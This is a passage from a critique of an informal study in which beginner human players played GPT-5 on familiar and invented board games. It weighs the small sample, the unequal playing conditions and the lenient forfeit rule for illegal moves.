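The organiser concluded that people were better at complex games and GPT-5 at simple ones, because complex games require a player to discover new strategies rather than just calculate a few moves ahead. The results for the two chess games, four in a row, and Hugs and Kisses fit this explanation. But Go and Shove were both in the middle group for complexity, and people won one while GPT-5 won the other.

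People and GPT-5 also played each other only once in each game, which is far too few matches to support a general rule. A single blunder could have reversed any of these results. In Hugs and Kisses, the human side finished behind the random player, more likely because of bad luck or confusion about the rules than a lasting weakness.

GPT-5 scored 13 out of 15 on the familiar games and 14 on the new ones, while people's scores fell from 14 to 9.5. Most of the human drop came from Hugs and Kisses, so it may mean little. The organiser had expected the models to do worse on the new games, where they couldn't draw on advice from their training data, but there is no sign that GPT-5 depended on having seen a game before.

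The people were beginners. Most had never played chess, and the organiser estimated that all of them were below a rating of 1000. They had up to five minutes per move and played on a graphical board, while the models had up to ten minutes and received text prompts. A model forfeited only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row, so the penalty for illegal moves was much more lenient than in Kaggle's competitions.

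People had no chance to practise either, although several found better strategies during a game and recovered from early mistakes. One player kept pushing her own pieces off the board in Shove until she understood how to use the rule, and she went on to win. A second game might have shown whether she had learned something that the models had not. As with GameBench, where one of the creators served as the human player, the results come from a few people on their first attempt. The models tested have also long since been replaced by newer ones.
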